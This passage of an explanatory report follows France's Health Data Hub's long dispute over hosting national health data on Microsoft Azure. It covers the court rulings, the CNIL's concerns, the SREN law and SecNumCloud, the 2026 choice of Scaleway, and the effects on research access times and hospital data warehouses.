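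The other risk was that American authorities would demand data held in Europe. The judge agreed with the CNIL that this could not be ruled out. Microsoft's technical precautions did not make access to the data impossible, and if the company obeyed a demand under section 702, it would breach the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

The judge still refused to suspend the platform, for three reasons:

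- Schrems II had not ruled on American companies processing data inside the EU.
- The applicants had shown the risk of a breach but no actual breach, and the data were pseudonymised.
- Research on Covid-19 served an important public interest, and the Hub had no equivalent technical means available.

The last reason was tied to the pandemic. The judge told the CNIL to check that each project concerned Covid-19, was urgent enough to justify using the platform, and had no satisfactory alternative. The ruling therefore gave little support to using Azure for health research in general.

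The judge also ordered the Hub to sign a new contract amendment within 15 days. It had to cover every Microsoft service that might process health data and specify that only EU or member-state law could oblige Microsoft to disclose the data. The amendment clarified Microsoft's duty to the Hub but could not cancel its obligations under American law, so Microsoft would have to break one or the other if the two conflicted.

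### A promise to leave within two years

The judge noted that the authorities wanted to remove the risk as soon as possible, perhaps by changing provider. In a letter to the CNIL on 19 November 2020, the health minister, Olivier Véran, said he shared its president's aim of adopting a new technical solution in less than two years, which committed him to a deadline of 19 November 2022.

Sources disagree about the deadline. An MP's later question, published by the Assemblée nationale, gives a maximum of 18 months, while Le Quotidien du Médecin reported a promise to move before the end of 2022. The two-year limit is the most reliable because the Conseil d'État (2025) took it from the case file when it examined the letter. The 18 months may have been a target within that limit.

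Philippe Latombe, an MP who became one of the main critics of the hosting, thought even two years was too long. In *Délai de retrait excessif de l'hébergement par Microsoft des données de HDH*, Latombe (2020) asked why the government needed more than 12 months. The question lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in June 2022. Le Grand, speaking for the CNIL, however, told MPs in March 2021 that two years struck a fair balance between protecting the data and supporting research.

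In January 2022 the Hub withdrew its request for CNIL authorisation to host the main SNDS data. It remained on Azure and continued to serve individual projects, but could not offer researchers the permanent national database it had been created to build. The Hub still had no new host when the November deadline passed.

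## The long exit from Microsoft, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, while the Hub was still on Azure, the European Commission adopted the Data Privacy Framework, which again allows companies to transfer personal data to the United States under certain conditions.

According to the Cour des comptes' *Les enjeux de souveraineté des systèmes d'information civils de l'État* (2025), the CNIL still wanted the Hub's host to be under exclusive EU jurisdiction or to hold a certification such as SecNumCloud. The new framework covers transfers, but not the CNIL's other concern, American demands for data held in the EU.

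### EMC2 and the courts

On 21 December 2023 the CNIL nevertheless authorised the Hub to run one large project, a data warehouse called EMC2, on Microsoft's Azure for three years. The Hub had won a tender to build it at the end of 2021 from the European Medicines Agency, the EU's medicines regulator. A data warehouse is a lasting collection of records that researchers can reuse for many studies. EMC2 would combine patient records from four partner hospitals with the same patients' data from the SNDS.

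The CNIL agreed because a government study had found that no provider not subject to foreign law could meet the Hub's needs in time. The CNIL regretted that the state had not used its health-data policy to encourage a European provider that could do the work.

The study's results were more mixed than this suggests. The Cour des comptes reports that no French commercial cloud met more than 51% of EMC2's requirements, but that the study rated the functions of the CASD, a French centre that gives researchers secure access to confidential data, as highly compliant. The CASD had a suitable service, although that does not prove it could have delivered EMC2 on schedule.

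French cloud companies and free-software groups asked the Conseil d'État to suspend the authorisation, and the judge refused in March 2024. InterHop had already failed to have the 2021 decree on the SNDS annulled. When the government announced in early February 2026 that the Hub would change host, another case was still undecided and no court had ordered the Hub to leave Azure.

### The SREN law and SecNumCloud

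Parliament went further than the courts. Article 31 of the SREN law of 21 May 2024 applies when the state, its operators or certain public bodies use a private company's cloud. It sets two conditions, and both must be met:

- The data are particularly sensitive, either because the law protects their secrecy or because the state needs them for its essential tasks.
- A breach would be likely to harm public order, public safety, people's health or lives, or intellectual property.

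The provider must then protect the data against any access by non-European authorities that EU or national law does not authorise.

The second condition gives ministries room to avoid the rule. The education ministry, for example, relied on the two conditions to justify using an American company's product for its staff data. At a hearing published by the Assemblée nationale in March 2026, the state's auditors said ministries had no common guidance on which data met the test. The Hub has much less room because the article names it.

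The law also allows exemptions for projects that had already begun. The responsible minister must publish the reasons, and the prime minister must approve them. An exemption can last no more than 18 months after an acceptable cloud service becomes available in France. The law left the definition of "acceptable" to a decree due within six months. The government missed that deadline, so for a time the Hub had no official criteria for meeting its legal duty.

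HDS, the ordinary certification for hosting health data, could not settle the matter because it covers how a host manages security, and Azure already had it when the ministry chose Microsoft. SecNumCloud, which the French cybersecurity agency Anssi awards to individual cloud services, has stricter technical requirements and also restricts who can control the provider. The provider must have its registered office in the EU, and non-European shareholders may hold no more than 24% of it individually and 39% together. These limits make it harder for a foreign government to reach the data through a parent company.

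### What Microsoft told the Senate

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath before a Senate inquiry into public purchasing. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without the French authorities' agreement. He said he could not, but that this had never happened.

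Carniaux said Microsoft checked whether each American request was legally valid, contested invalid ones, and tried to redirect requests to the customer concerned. These safeguards reduce unjustified disclosure, but they do not let Microsoft refuse a valid order. His answer confirmed the risk the Conseil d'État had recognised in 2020.

A year later, the MP Cyrielle Chatelain concluded in *Les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques dans le secteur du numérique* (2026) that the legal and technical safeguards were not enough to remove the risk. She wrote the report for an inquiry chaired by Philippe Latombe, the long-standing critic of the Hub's hosting.

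### From an interim copy to Scaleway

The government first planned to leave Azure in two stages. On 1 July 2025 the Hub opened a tender for an interim system, under which a provider not subject to foreign law would host a copy of the main SNDS database. The rest of the platform would move later. Chatelain notes that the interim system relied on technology from Oracle, another American company.

The Hub showed the plan to the Dinum, the state's digital directorate, which had strong reservations. Laurent Vilboeuf, then the Hub's acting director, told the inquiry that, on closer analysis, a full move would take about as long and cost less. On 6 February 2026 the health minister, Stéphanie Rist, cancelled the tender and announced a direct move to a permanent host.

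The Hub chose that host through UGAP, the purchasing body that the ministry had used to buy Azure. This time eight providers in UGAP's cloud catalogue competed. Over two and a half months, they submitted offers against more than 350 technical requirements, and the Hub questioned them for over 28 hours. Experts from the Dinum, Inria and the health ministry helped with the assessment. On 23 April the Hub announced that it had chosen Scaleway (Plateforme des données de santé, 2026).

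Six days later, the Hub's new director, Hela Ghariani, told MPs that none of the offers met every requirement (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 33*, 2026). She said the Hub and its advisers believed they could work around the gaps without unreasonable delays or security risks.

The Hub also asked how each provider would keep the platform running if a supplier outside EU jurisdiction withdrew its support. This matters especially for clouds such as Bleu and S3NS, which European companies run on American technology. These companies may be well protected against foreign demands for data but still depend on American suppliers for updates.

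The Hub's announcement called Scaleway's cloud "sovereign" but did not mention SecNumCloud, and said that some necessary security options had yet to be built. The announcement therefore does not show that Scaleway held the SecNumCloud qualification in April 2026, and the Hub's choice of Scaleway is not evidence that the company has obtained it since.

The SecNumCloud qualification may not be strictly necessary. Article 31 requires protection from foreign authorities but does not name SecNumCloud, and the CNIL had said it would accept a host under exclusive EU jurisdiction as an alternative. As a French company, Scaleway is much less exposed to American orders than Microsoft, but French ownership is little evidence of technical security. The Cour des comptes made a similar point about Place, the state's procurement platform, whose French host was not exposed to foreign law but did not apply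 all of SecNumCloud's security criteria.

### What has moved and what it costs

According to the announcement, the Hub would get its own copy of the main SNDS database between the end of 2026 and early 2027. In early December 2026 that period was only beginning. Ghariani had told MPs that the Hub would first need a security audit and the CNIL's authorisation.

The projects already on the platform will take longer to move. More than 250 were running on Azure in April 2026, and Ghariani said the Hub would keep its Azure platform for another 12 to 18 months to avoid stopping them. On that timetable, the Hub will still be paying Microsoft in 2027. Some press reports confuse choosing a new host with moving to it, and describe the move as finished. One of Chatelain's headings presents the exit as finally achieved, though the text below it describes work still to come.

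Most of the cost of moving is the work of the Hub's own developers. Two Scaleway experts will join them during development, and the Hub does not plan to hire another company to manage the project. Microsoft charges for actual use and the Hub orders its services quarterly, so there is no separate fee for leaving. The main extra expense is running two platforms at once. The contract with Microsoft was due to end in October 2026, but the Hub expected to extend it to cover the transition.

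Ghariani said Scaleway's offer was among the cheapest and that simulations showed no substantial difference in running costs. She made this estimate before the partners had settled the technical details, including how the Hub would reserve computing capacity.

Moving to a SecNumCloud host can raise costs. When the finance ministry's IT agency moved a data-exchange service called Piste from the state's own data centres to such a host, the service's annual operating and hosting costs rose from €0.52 million to €2.85 million, according to the Cour des comptes. Part of the increase paid for twice the capacity and better reliability. The Hub already pays for a commercial cloud, so its costs should rise less, if at all.

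The French rules may also complicate cooperation with other countries. The regulation creating the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing health data across the EU, requires the bodies that give access to data to store the data in Europe, but it does not require the protection from foreign law that France demands. Ghariani told the Assemblée nationale that France would want to refuse to share data with countries with weaker protections, and that she expected legal challenges to such refusals.

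### What the dispute cost research

The most serious consequence was that the Hub had no copy of the SNDS. In 2025 CNAM, the health insurance fund, was still doing much of the work of supplying these data to researchers, although the law had given that job to the Hub. When a project needs SNDS data, the Hub's staff send instructions to CNAM, which extracts the records. CNAM became a bottleneck because it also had to run the health insurance system.

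The Cour des comptes put the average time between submitting a project and receiving the data at 18 months. Finland took between six and eleven months, and Germany planned to take three. UK Biobank took less than four months in 2022, but it is a less useful comparison because it holds data on volunteers who joined a research study.

Companies submitted about a hundred requests a year from 2018 to 2020, but only 54 in 2022. The number returned to nearly a hundred in 2023. The auditors attributed the fall to the waiting times, although the pandemic may also have affected companies' research plans.

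Access improved before the hosting problem was solved. According to the Hub, the average wait fell from 18 months to four in 2024, excluding the CNIL's review. That review added 65 days on average, for a total of about six months. The Hub had lent staff to CNAM to help prepare the data. Under a November 2023 agreement, the Hub could also sign contracts with some research teams itself, but this covered only about ten projects.

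This improvement suggests that the choice of Microsoft caused only part of the delay. The Hub and CNAM also had overlapping responsibilities and too few people preparing data, and they could reduce both problems without changing host. But their solution used the Hub's staff to work around the Hub's lack of its own copy of the data. With a copy, the Hub could prepare datasets directly.

The Hub's staff grew from about 35 full-time posts in 2020 to more than 100 in 2023. Its project portfolio grew by 60% in 2024, and it was supporting 183 projects in June 2025. In 2024 there were more than 300 extractions from the SNDS and 32 operations to match records from different sources. These figures measure activity rather than scientific results, and they cannot show how many studies researchers abandoned or never proposed.

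The copy on Scaleway can speed up only the stage after a project has passed its scientific and ethical review and received the CNIL's authorisation. It also will not fill the gaps in the main database, which still lacks medical details such as body mass index and smoking habits. Parliament widened the SNDS in 2019 to include more medical data, but little of it has reached the main database.

The dispute also delayed a risk unrelated to Microsoft. In October 2020 the CNIL warned that copying data on the whole population would give attackers another target and require regular transfers between CNAM and the Hub.

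### Why leaving took so long

The Hub says its exit from Microsoft took so long because French clouds were not ready. It assessed them in 2019, 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2026. Ghariani said important functions had appeared since 2023, including better control of users' access, encryption-key management and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The 51% result in the 2023 study supports the Hub's explanation.

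Critics blame a lack of political will. Chatelain describes years of inertia despite repeated warnings. Michel Paulin, who ran OVH when the ministry chose Microsoft, told the Senate inquiry that nobody could know there was no alternative without holding a competition. OVH had wanted the work, but the inquiry criticised the original market study for similar reasons, finding that the ministry's consultations with providers had consisted of unprepared telephone calls.

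The Cour des comptes thought the state could have made more use of the CASD, at least as a temporary host. The centre had operated since 2010, already had some links to the SNDS, and obtained its HDS certificate in December 2019. The state might have been able to use it without a tender, through an agreement between public bodies. The centre would have needed more graphics processors and more capacity for peaks in demand, but the auditors did not consider these obstacles insurmountable.

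Chatelain also questions the influence of the consulting firm Capgemini, which helped the ministry define the platform's functions, handled the UGAP contract through which Azure was available, and had a training partnership with Microsoft. Capgemini's chief executive said clients always made the decisions. These ties create a clear conflict-of-interest risk, but they do not show that Capgemini chose Azure for its own benefit.

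The case for a lack of political will is strongest after 2023. In December 2023, *Fédérer les acteurs de l'écosystème pour libérer l'utilisation secondaire des données* (Fauchier-Magnan and Fradel, 2023) presented the work of a government mission led by Jérôme Marchand-Arvier. The mission called 24 months an ambitious but credible time for moving the SNDS copy to a SecNumCloud host. Yet when the government asked the mission for a new plan for using health data, it left hosting out of the instructions.

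The Cour des comptes regretted that the Hub had taken no active steps towards the move after that report. The Hub replied that it held regular discussions with the Dinum and followed developments in the industry. But selecting a host in 2026 took only two and a half months, which suggests that the Hub could have tested the market properly much sooner.

Both explanations are partly right. French clouds improved, and moving the whole platform in 2020 would have been difficult. But the Hub eventually accepted an offer that did not meet all its requirements, and planned to work around the gaps. If the state had been as willing to compromise earlier, the Hub could probably have started its move sooner, or at least obtained its SNDS copy from an interim host.

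### The audit of hospital data warehouses

On 26 November 2026 the Cour des comptes published an audit of the data warehouses that hospitals have built from their own patients' records. The warehouses contain much of the clinical information that the SNDS lacks. Boero (2026) reports in *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* that the public authorities had put €75 million into them. The auditors recognised progress but regretted that the warehouses' hosting did not always have to meet the highest sovereignty standard.

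The SREN law may help explain this gap, because Article 31 names the Hub but not hospitals. The strictest hosting rules can therefore apply to the Hub while similar or more detailed records are stored elsewhere under weaker rules. Moving the Hub to Scaleway will not change how hospitals host their data.

The audit also found that research had been slow to benefit. France had 54 hospital data warehouses, according to What's Up Doc's *Données de santé* (2026). Of the 16 that received money from France 2030, the state's investment plan, fewer than half reported scientific publications based on their data. The newer warehouses may still produce more, since publications take time, but the hospitals lacked secure long-term funding.

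The headline of Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Plateforme des données de santé* presents the audit as confirming the end of the Hub's role as the single access point for university hospitals' data warehouses. The Hub is still the entry point for research requests to use the SNDS. But a researcher who wants records from several hospitals may have to deal with each one separately, the kind of fragmentation a national platform was meant to reduce.
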